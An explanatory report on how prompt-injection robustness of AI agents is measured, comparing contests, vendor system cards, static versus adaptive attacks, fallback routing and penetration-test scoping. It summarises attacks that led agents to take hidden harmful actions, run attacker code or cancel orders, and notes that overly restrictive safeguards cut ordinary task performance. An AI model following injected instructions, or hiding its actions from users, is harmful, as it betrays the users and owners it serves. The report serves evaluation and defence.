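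### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

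Human attackers' success rates can vary widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

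Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios even though only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rates per attempt are low partly because people could test drafts before submitting an attack for judging, and every draft counted as an attempt. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. One participant's template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer.

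The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, in effect turning them into a static test. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that had first broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but those that had first broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A static test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look invulnerable.

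Several of OpenAI's own prompt injection benchmarks have a related problem. They are saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish them, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports scores above 97%. OpenAI trained the model GPT-Red to attack other models, rewarding it for successful attacks and rewarding the defending models for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In a copy of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

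This reverses the result of the earlier contest, but the human figure may understate what people can do. GPT-5.1 joined the original competition only for its second main wave, and participants divided their time among many models. OpenAI's post also doesn't give the number of attempts allowed to either side. Still, the result weakens the claim by Dziemian and colleagues that their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to this kind of attack. They reason that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But these advantages make the rates an upper bound only if no later attacker is more skilled than the participants were.

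OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a large improvement, but the model was trained against the same attacker, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against others. Similarly, a classifier trained against one kind of pixel change may fail against another.

### No successes in 720 attempts

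Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

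Each of the three models faced 720 attempts, rather than 720 in total. The post does not make this clear, but it follows from the other percentages. Without auto mode or other safeguards, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. One success in 720 attempts would be 0.14%, so the total must have been larger. Two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each model, give 0.09%.

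The test was static for these models because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them in response to auto mode. Even without auto mode, the Claude models resisted all but about two of the 2,160 attempts, so the test could show almost nothing about how much protection auto mode adds.

The attacks were strong enough, however, to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts (137 of 720) when it ran in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with full access, and in 5.83% (42) when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI had published its 0.05% figure for the same model two days before the cutoff date for the software versions in this test. The two tests differ in several ways. Trajectory Labs used indirect injections and its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's connection, and a competitor of OpenAI paid for the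 work. Even so, a buyer who saw only one of these figures would have a very incomplete idea of the model's robustness.

### What a result of zero can rule out

A system can have a success rate above zero and still survive 720 attempts. As with attempt budgets, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that remains plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

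(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper 95% confidence bound, because any higher success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no successes.

With 720 attempts on one model, the bound is about 0.4% per attempt. With 72 scenarios, it is about 4% per scenario, where a scenario counts as a success if any of its ten attempts works. The 0.4% bound applies to further attempts at the same 72 scenarios. The 4% bound is the better one for other scenarios of the same kind, because the ten attempts at each scenario repeat the same attack.

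If attacks always succeeded in 4% of all such scenarios and never in the rest, a random sample of 72 would miss every vulnerable scenario about 5% of the time (0.96^72), however often the testers repeated each run. The true success rate per attempt would then be 4%, ten times the bound from the 720 attempts. Combining the three models raises the number of attempts to 2,160 but adds no new scenarios.

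Both bounds assume that future attacks resemble the 72 in the test. Let q be the share of attacks that are of some other kind, and let r be their success rate. The overall rate is then

(1 − q) × p + q × r

The test limits p, the success rate of the kind of attack it tried, but gives no information about r, the success rate of the other kind. If one attack in ten is of the other kind (q = 0.1) and two-thirds of those succeed, the overall success rate is 6.7% even if p is zero. An attacker who learns which kind works will use only that kind, so q becomes 1 and the overall rate becomes r.

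Anthropic's post also reports results for a different kind of attack. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the auto mode classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures count the classifier's misses, not completed attacks on users, but they show that a result of zero in one test may not hold in another.

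### Fifteen runs of another attack

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation of the result and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks that arrive through malicious software packages. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's machine, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger ran three variants five times each and reported success rates of 60% to 80%.

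In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports three, three and four successes out of five for the three variants. The 95% confidence interval for three out of five is about 15% to 95%. Combining the variants gives 10 out of 15, or 67%, with an interval of roughly 38% to 88%. The sample is too small to rank the variants or estimate a rate precisely, but it easily rules out a rate of 0.4% for this attack. At that rate, three successes in five runs would happen less than once in a million such tests.

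The two results don't contradict each other, because Rehberger used a different attack. He also built and refined it before counting its successes, so his success rate measures how reliably the finished attack works. It doesn't show how many ideas failed first, or how often a typical malicious web page would succeed. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

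Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. By his account in The Next Web, the company replied that auto mode is there for convenience, relies on a "best-effort" classifier and does not guarantee security. Anthropic's announcement had said, less bluntly, that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and had recommended that people review important changes to live systems themselves. If Anthropic had presented auto mode as a security boundary, meaning a control it commits to keeping unbroken, one reliable attack would have shown that the control had failed. A best-effort control can still be useful if it stops most attacks, so it should be judged by the share it stops, preferably in tests where attackers adapt to it. But users who rely on such a control also need another one, such as running the agent on an isolated machine, to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

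### The objection that real attackers have limits

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. One could object that few real attackers have this much freedom. They have to pay for queries, services ban suspicious accounts, and an attacker who emails an AI office assistant may never learn what the assistant did with the message. A defence that fails after 800 tries might be good enough if no attacker gets more than ten tries.

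The attacks in these experiments didn't need a huge number of queries. Successful searches by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. More than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) allowed only ten rounds of queries in attacks on web-browsing agents. The average success rate was still about 92%, across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also read the page's code.

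The amount of feedback these attackers receive seems harder to justify than their computing budget. Zhang and colleagues' attacker could read a defence's explanations of its decisions, and Nasr and colleagues' search program received the filters' confidence scores. Few outsiders would see either. But an attacker can sometimes get the same information by practising elsewhere. OpenAI tried this on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated version, then achieved all three of its goals on the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Limiting queries to the live machine would have done little to prevent this.

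The objection is therefore strongest when an attacker can't obtain a similar system, gets only a few tries, and leaves traces that someone will act on. A company that runs its own private agent may be in this position, but a vendor whose product anyone can buy should probably assume that attackers have as many tries as they want.

### Measuring effort instead

If attackers eventually break every system, the success rate with an unlimited budget is always 100%, but the effort they needed can still show which system is stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that attacks AI models to test their safeguards, and it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Davies (2025), who leads the team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives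 a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is consistent with those figures.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent figure, from May 2026: the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This doesn't show that progress has stopped since the seven-hour result, because effort depends heavily on the type of harm. Davies gives five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. It is also unclear whether the six hours are one person's working time or the elapsed time for several people. The team uses software that can send thousands of prompts, so hours alone don't measure all of the effort.

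An attack can take many times more effort and still be cheap. If an expert's time costs £150 an hour, ten minutes costs £25 and seven hours costs £1,050. The higher price might deter a casual attacker, but a criminal group could easily pay it if it could find someone with the skill. A measure of effort is most useful to an owner who can compare it with something specific, such as the time staff take to notice an attack or the money a thief could gain.

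The time needed to find an attack is a poor measure when attackers can share what they find. An attack that took seven hours to discover may take the next person only a few minutes to copy. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. A tester should therefore report both how long the attack took to find and how often the finished attack works. For an attacker with a small fixed budget, such as ten emails, the success rate within that budget is still the better measure.

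Effort figures also need to include the people who gave up. Suppose five experts attack a system. Three succeed after 2, 6 and 9 hours, and two give up after 20 hours. The median time to success is 9 hours, since two experts were faster and two would have needed more than 20 hours. Averaging only the three successful times would give about 5.7 hours and make the system look weaker than it was.

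## What one score says about a whole system

Success rates and effort figures describe the system that testers attacked, but companies usually publish them under a model's name. One name can cover several systems, because the vendor may put different filters around the same model or send some requests to another model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports attack success rates for Fable 5.1 ranging from zero to 56.87%.

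### One name, many results

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra controls on biology and hacking, but only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser controls. Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests on Fable 5.1 across several surfaces, the settings in which an agent takes in outside material. These include coding, where the agent reads files, and computer use, where it operates a graphical interface.

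The table gives the main results. Gray Swan built the static benchmark from attacks in its public competitions and also built the automated attackers for coding and computer use. The added safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguards also include the auto mode classifier.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
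|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark, three surfaces | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | No figure |
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

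The 1.0% and the 9.26% can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The static benchmark's success rate for a single attempt was 0.1%, so the first coding attacker succeeded about ninety times as often. Much of this difference is probably the usual gap between static and adaptive attacks. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model.

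The weakest surface also differed between tests. On the static benchmark, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Against the trained attackers, coding was by far the weakest surface, and only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded in computer use. A buyer who used the benchmark to decide where to take extra care would probably have chosen the wrong surface.

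Even the browser figures do not cover every version a customer might use. Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork, which always has the probes switched on, so the 2.64% describes a configuration no customer can get. The 0% describes the product with auto mode. There is no published figure for the probes without auto mode, although the true rate is presumably between the two.

### An older model behind the name

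Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5.1, but it resisted the first coding attacker much better. This table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded against four models, all with extended thinking on.

| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
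| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Fable 5.1's weak result in the first column comes mostly from another model. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect hacking in requests to Fable 5.1. When the classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, to answer instead. In this test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier never rerouted Sonnet 5's requests.

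The system's success rate is a weighted average. If f is the share of requests that go to the fallback model,

system rate = f × (rate on the fallback model) + (1 − f) × (rate on the named model)

With f at 95%, this gives 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.3%, which matches the published figure to within rounding. The value of f depends on the type of work. In the static benchmark, about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% in computer use and tool use. Two firms using Fable 5.1 could therefore have quite different exposure if the classifier flags one firm's ordinary work as hacking more often than the other's.

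A control against one threat had made the system more vulnerable to another. The classifier is meant to stop users from misusing a strong model, but it sent the injected material to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic reports that it is working on how its classifiers interact. The static benchmark did not reveal the problem. Its attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs on the fallback model and 4 of 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1. These rates are almost the same, although five successes are too few to rule out a real difference.

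The data can't establish whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack if it had answered every request. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those may have contained weaker or less obvious attacks. Repeating the test with the fallback off would be the obvious way to find out, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on for security reasons.

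The results from the stronger attacker are somewhat better evidence. About 64% of its requests to Fable 5.1 went to the fallback model, where roughly 89% of attempts must have succeeded to produce the overall rate. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The same attacker succeeded directly against Fable 5 and Opus 5, whose requests the classifier also filtered. Fable 5.1 itself therefore seems more robust than either, though it is unclear by how much.

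The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 fell from second place to last, and with the probes on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of the four. Its lead over Sonnet 5 was only three points, which could be chance with 40 scenarios. The attacker broke Sonnet 5 in 35 of the scenarios and Fable 5.1 in 36, so Sonnet 5 was still slightly ahead by that count. The rate rose about sixfold for Fable 5.1 and 34-fold for Opus 5, so no single factor converts one attacker's results into the other's.

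Some attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself, not just the fallback model, Opus 4.8. The software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, but that is true only of the coding tests. In the browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, eight of them against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the attempts and accounted for 20 successes, so attacks on it worked about 17% of the time, compared with about 0.9% for Fable 5.1. In computer use, one of the two successes was against Fable 5.1.

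Routing also makes it risky to apply one configuration's result to another with the same weights. In June 2026, Anthropic reported agentic safety results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5". Fable 5's additional safeguards can change which model answers, so this extension is less reliable than it would be if they could only block attacks. The September summary instead applies a Fable result to Mythos. It credits Mythos 5.1 with the company's best result on the static benchmark, although Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its fallback. Neither card shows whether Mythos 5.1 would do better or worse than Fable 5.1 in the coding test.

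### OpenAI's figures, and which ones are current

OpenAI tests direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, separately from indirect ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. But on Gray Swan's static benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

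The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's own figure and Gray Swan's. If 0.21% of attempts succeed on average, 15 independent attempts would produce a success in at most 3.1% of scenarios. (OpenAI averages over queries to the model, which may not correspond exactly to attempts.) Differences between the attacks are a more likely cause. OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red and used the same approach in training Astra, while people wrote Gray Swan's attacks for its competitions.

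GPT-6 is also a family of models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, taking both figures from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. If these figures are right, indirect attacks succeed nearly 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against Luna as against Astra. Sol and Astra both resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so a buyer who saw only that score would think them equally secure.

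The order within a family isn't stable either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna was then more robust than Sol.

An average over many kinds of attack can hide one that works unusually well. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate is such an average. For one family of direct attacks, called Fake Chain-of-Thought, The Hacker News (2026) reports only that the success rate fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. The true rate for that family could be as low as the average or nearly 200 times higher.

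The GPT-6 figures replace those for GPT-5.6. The Fable 5.1 figures are already out of date, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that model's successor on 9 November. The new model has its own system card with a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A buyer of Fable 5.2 should start from that section. The results for 5.1 still show how routing can affect a score, but the new version may not route requests the same way or resist the same attacks.

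### Combining surfaces into one number

Suppose a company wants a single figure for each of two systems that use tools and browse the web. Attacks on system A succeed 1% of the time in tool use and 20% in browsing. Attacks on system B succeed 6% of the time in both. The company can combine each system's rates in several ways.

| Rule | System A | System B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.5% | 6% | B |
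| 90% tool use, 10% browsing | 2.9% | 6% | A |
| Weakest surface only | 20% | 6% | B |

If w is the share of attacks that come through browsing, A's overall rate is 1% + 19% × w. This equals B's rate when w is 5/19, or about 26%. A is better only when w is below that.

The weights should reflect where attacks arrive, which may differ from where employees spend their time. If staff use tools for 90% of their work but strangers can reach the agent only through web pages, browsing should get nearly all of the weight. The weakest-surface rule accounts for attackers who choose the surface where they succeed most often, and is safer when the owner can't predict what attackers will do.

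An attacker might also try both surfaces. With one independent attempt at each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8%, for A and 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, for B. Adding a surface can't lower this chance, but it can lower the average success rate. A vendor could therefore improve its agent's average score by adding a feature that attackers rarely break, even though the feature gives them another way in.

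A system that does at least as well as another on every surface comes out ahead or level however the surfaces are weighted. Fable 5.1's rates are no higher than Fable 5's in any test that Anthropic reports, with or without added safeguards, so it is at least as robust as its predecessor in these tests, though some of the differences are small. Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 can't be ranked without weights, because Sonnet 5 did better in coding and the browser, while Fable 5.1 did better in computer use.

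All of this assumes that the rates come from comparable tests. Averaging Fable 5.1's 9.26%, 0.07% and 2.64% would give about 4%, but that figure would have no clear meaning because the three tests used different attackers and allowed different numbers of attempts. Reporting the rates separately avoids this problem, and a company that knows system A's weakness is browsing can turn browsing off. However, vendors don't always publish separate rates. VentureBeat pointed out that, unlike Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not break attack success rates down by surface.

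### Two published composites

Gray Swan's static benchmark is the closest thing to an industry index for indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from it. The version Anthropic reports has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and computer use.

Fable 5.1's published overall score of 1.0% is a weighted average of its rates on three surfaces. Equal weights would give about 1.5%, so the lower published score implies that computer use has only about a fifth of the weight. The 4.1% computer-use rate is the relevant figure for a firm that bought Fable 5.1 just to operate graphical interfaces. Gray Swan did not test Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 in computer use, so that model's overall score excludes this surface. Excluding the same scenarios from Fable 5.1's score would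 lower it to 0.3% or less.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% are also hard to compare. OpenAI's reported set of 1,810 attacks differs from Anthropic's by six, which could hardly explain the gap. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on, and Fable 5.1 with its blocking classifiers and fallback but without injection probes. Attackers in a competition tailor their attacks to the models they face, so those models later do worse on a benchmark made from the results. Anthropic therefore leaves out models that the competitors had targeted. The benchmark probably shows a real difference between Fable 5.1 and Astra on these attacks, but it can't show how they would compare against attacks written specifically for each.

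IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric*, as documented in July 2025, offers a more compressed score for companies testing their own applications. It rates a prompt template (the fixed instructions around a user's input) from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The software sends the template three categories of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Basic attacks ask directly for unwanted output, intermediate ones use ordinary language to prepare the model to follow instructions, and advanced ones require knowledge of how the model encodes text or access to internal resources. The software then searches the replies for a list of refusal phrases, and any reply without one counts against the template.

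The documentation does not give the weights of the three categories. If they were equal, a template that failed every advanced attack and no others would score 0.67, the same as one that failed every basic attack and no others, although far more people could break the second.

The score can be higher or lower than the model's actual robustness, although IBM describes it as a lower bound. IBM's reason is that a model may deflect an attack with a clarifying question or an unrelated answer, which the software counts as a failure. This lowers the score. But a model can also apologise, use a listed phrase and then do what the attacker asked, which the software counts as a successful defence. This raises the score, as does the omission of attacks from the software's limited list. The errors can be large, as the keyword-matching results for translated requests showed.

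A verbal summary can leave out even more than a score. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the new model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did similarly or better on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow certain malicious instructions. In tests of misuse by the agent's own user, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The announcement is accurate about the injection tests, but someone worried about dishonest employees would also need the system card's findings on misuse.

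### What no attack rate contains

A leaked lunch menu and a leaked payroll file each count as one success in an attack rate. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. That matters a good deal to a customer but doesn't change the 2.64% rate. Severity can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the earlier example, a successful attack costs the owner £50,000 through a tool and £1,000 through the browser. The expected loss from one attack on system A is then £500 through tools and £200 through the browser. For system B, the figures are £3,000 and £60. An attacker who wants to do the most damage will go through the tools in either case, so A is now much safer, even though B's weakest surface had the lower success rate.

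Some successful attacks can also spread from one agent to others. Cross describes injections, found by OpenAI's red team in simulated environments, that made an agent copy the attack into its email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could pick it up. A test that scores each agent separately would record one success, however many other agents the attack could reach.

Components outside the test don't affect the attack rate. In May 2026, according to Cross, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its software for connecting models to tools. The software matched the model's output to a tool in a way that could let an injected instruction run unauthorised code on the machine. Attacking the model alone would not have revealed this problem. Measuring an attack rate for the whole product might have, but only if the tests exercised the faulty part.

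An attacker can also steal the weights, then run the model with no filters, fallback or query limits and search for attacks in private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security under its own heading, alongside sandboxing and the monitoring of internal use. Tests can also miss poisoned training data. A model with a backdoor may resist every attack in a test because none contains the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

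Detection and recovery depend mostly on the organisation that runs the system. Two firms might each have an assistant against which 2% of attacks succeed. At one firm, an alert goes off and staff cut the assistant's access to customer records within ten minutes. The other firm learns from a customer a month later that records were stolen. The first firm loses far less, even though both assistants have the same score.

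The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much a defence impairs ordinary use. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. According to paddo, cyber safeguards made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

### When one number is enough

A single score is most useful for tracking one system over time under one protocol. The owner can keep the attacks, judge, settings and weights constant, so many of the errors that distort comparisons between vendors stay roughly the same from one test to the next. A change in the score is therefore informative even if its absolute level is wrong.

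The protocol has to stay the same in practice, which is hard to ensure. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default in Anthropic's programming interface had changed. In the corrected computer-use results, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without. Someone tracking the mislabelled runs could have mistaken the change of setting for a twentyfold improvement in the model.

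Tests also need replacing when attackers improve or models score at or near the maximum. OpenAI has dropped two saturated injection tests, and it warns against comparing safety scores from different system cards because the graders and data change. Anthropic is making the stronger coding attacker its main coding test. It has published results from both attackers for the same models, which gives readers one point of overlap between the old series and the new one.

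A test that can no longer rank good models can still detect when a new version is weaker than the old one. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and a failure there is a clear reason to investigate. Detecting a small change takes many attempts. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 4%, a test with 1,000 independent attempts on each version will usually detect it, because the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. With 100 attempts on each, the same rise is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. Repeated attempts at the same few scenarios provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

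IBM's metric can help detect changes in a system despite its faults. If the score for an unchanged template falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a model update, the owner should read the replies. The new model may be weaker, or it may only have started refusing in words that are not on the metric's list of refusal phrases.

A company can also use scores to set a minimum standard for deployment. It might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a defined set of attacks succeed on each surface. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 independent attacks per surface if none succeed, or about 475 if one does. The company should apply the limit to each surface separately. If it applied a 10% limit to the average instead, system A would pass with its 90-to-10 average of 2.9%, even though a fifth of the attacks on its browser succeed.

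A minimum score works better for rejecting systems than for approving them. An agent that fails against known attacks is unsafe to deploy regardless of its other properties, but one that passes may still have an untested connector or fallback model. Publishing the minimum also gives developers a reason to train against the test, so the test's owner should keep some attacks secret and replace them from time to time.

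## How a penetration test of an AI system is scoped

A penetration test can cover the connectors, fallback models and alerts that an attack success rate leaves out, but only if the owner lets the testers attack them. The owner and the testers agree on these permissions in a written scope before the test begins, and each limit in it restricts what the test can find.

### What conventional guidance supplies

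Most of the groundwork for scoping a penetration test predates AI. NIST's 2008 testing guide, SP 800-115, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. A successful attack often reveals new targets, which the testers must then return to the discovery phase to investigate, so nobody can list every step in advance, but the parties can still agree on boundaries. NIST recommends an assessment plan that sets out which systems the testers may attack, who may do the work, when and from where, how they handle sensitive data, and what happens if something goes wrong. Rules of engagement cover the same points and add permission for acts that the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its servers.

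AI complicates such a plan in four ways. An AI system's outputs vary, so testers need time to repeat attacks that failed once. Tests can change the system, because a planted document stays in the search index and an agent may keep what it read in memory. Another company often owns the model, so the testers need its permission. Finally, the system can do harm without exceeding its permissions. If injected text causes an assistant to email a contract to a stranger, the assistant uses its own mailbox and access to the file. Allahbakhsh and colleagues connect this to the confused deputy, an older problem in computer security in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority.

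### Purpose

Many owners want a test because a customer has asked for a report. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) recommends also identifying the worst outcome for the particular system and having the testers try to cause it within agreed limits.

The purpose also determines where the testers start. LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, a guide from a company that sells such tests, distinguishes architecture-led tests from threat-led ones. An architecture-led test begins with the design. The testers study diagrams, data flows, prompts and connectors, then work through the components and the trust boundaries between them, where less trusted material enters a more trusted part. The owner gets a list of weaknesses matched to components and fixes. A threat-led test begins with an attacker's goal. The testers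 chain together steps to reach it, often while the owner's security staff try to detect them. The owner gets an account of how far the attack went, which controls failed and what the staff noticed.

Each approach misses problems the other would find. A threat-led team that can divert a supplier payment through the office assistant's incoming mail may never discover that the search index shows board minutes to junior staff. An architecture-led team would probably find the index problem, but it might report three modest weaknesses separately without noticing that together they let an attacker divert a payment.

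LevelBlue recommends an architecture-led test for a new system and a threat-led test once the owner has fixed the basic weaknesses. LevelBlue sells both and so benefits from this advice, but the advice makes sense because testers who get in through the first obvious gap learn little about the other defences.

### The system boundary and its components

A conventional tester can set much of the scope from a list of network addresses. This is harder with an AI system because, as NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) points out, input can come from logs, plugins, sensors and retrieved documents as well as from users, and behaviour can change with context. A workable rule is to start with every component that can supply input to the model or act on its output. The owner can then exclude some of them deliberately rather than by oversight.

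Several guides contain lists that testers can use as a starting point for the scope. OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools it calls, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. For systems that retrieve documents, OWASP divides the test into the five stages that text passes through, from taking in a file to generating an answer. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* groups its tests under application, model, infrastructure and data.

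For adversarial exercises on agents, OWASP refers testers to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which OWASP helped to produce. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) calls the guide's methods practical and scenario-based. The guide has 12 threat categories and four phases (preparation, execution, analysis, and reporting), according to a documentation page titled *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)*.

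No single list is complete. For example, OWASP names memory poisoning as a threat to agents, but its four layers have no separate entry for memory or training data, so a team that copied the layers into a contract could easily leave both out. The table below is organized by component and draws mainly on OWASP's tests.

| Component | What testers examine | What they can't find if it is out of scope |
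|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether it follows hostile instructions, in one message and over a long conversation | Whether an attacker can steer the system with text |
| Prompts | Whether the standing instructions leak, and what they contain | Secrets that someone has written into the instructions |
| Retrieval | Which passages each user can retrieve, and whether planted text comes up | Leaks from one user's files to another |
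| Tools | Whether the software rejects an unauthorised command | Safeguards that exist only as instructions to the model |
| Memory | Whether planted text survives into later sessions | Attacks that take effect days later |
| Data pipeline | Who can add or change data, and how the software handles hostile files | Poisoned data and break-ins through file-reading software |
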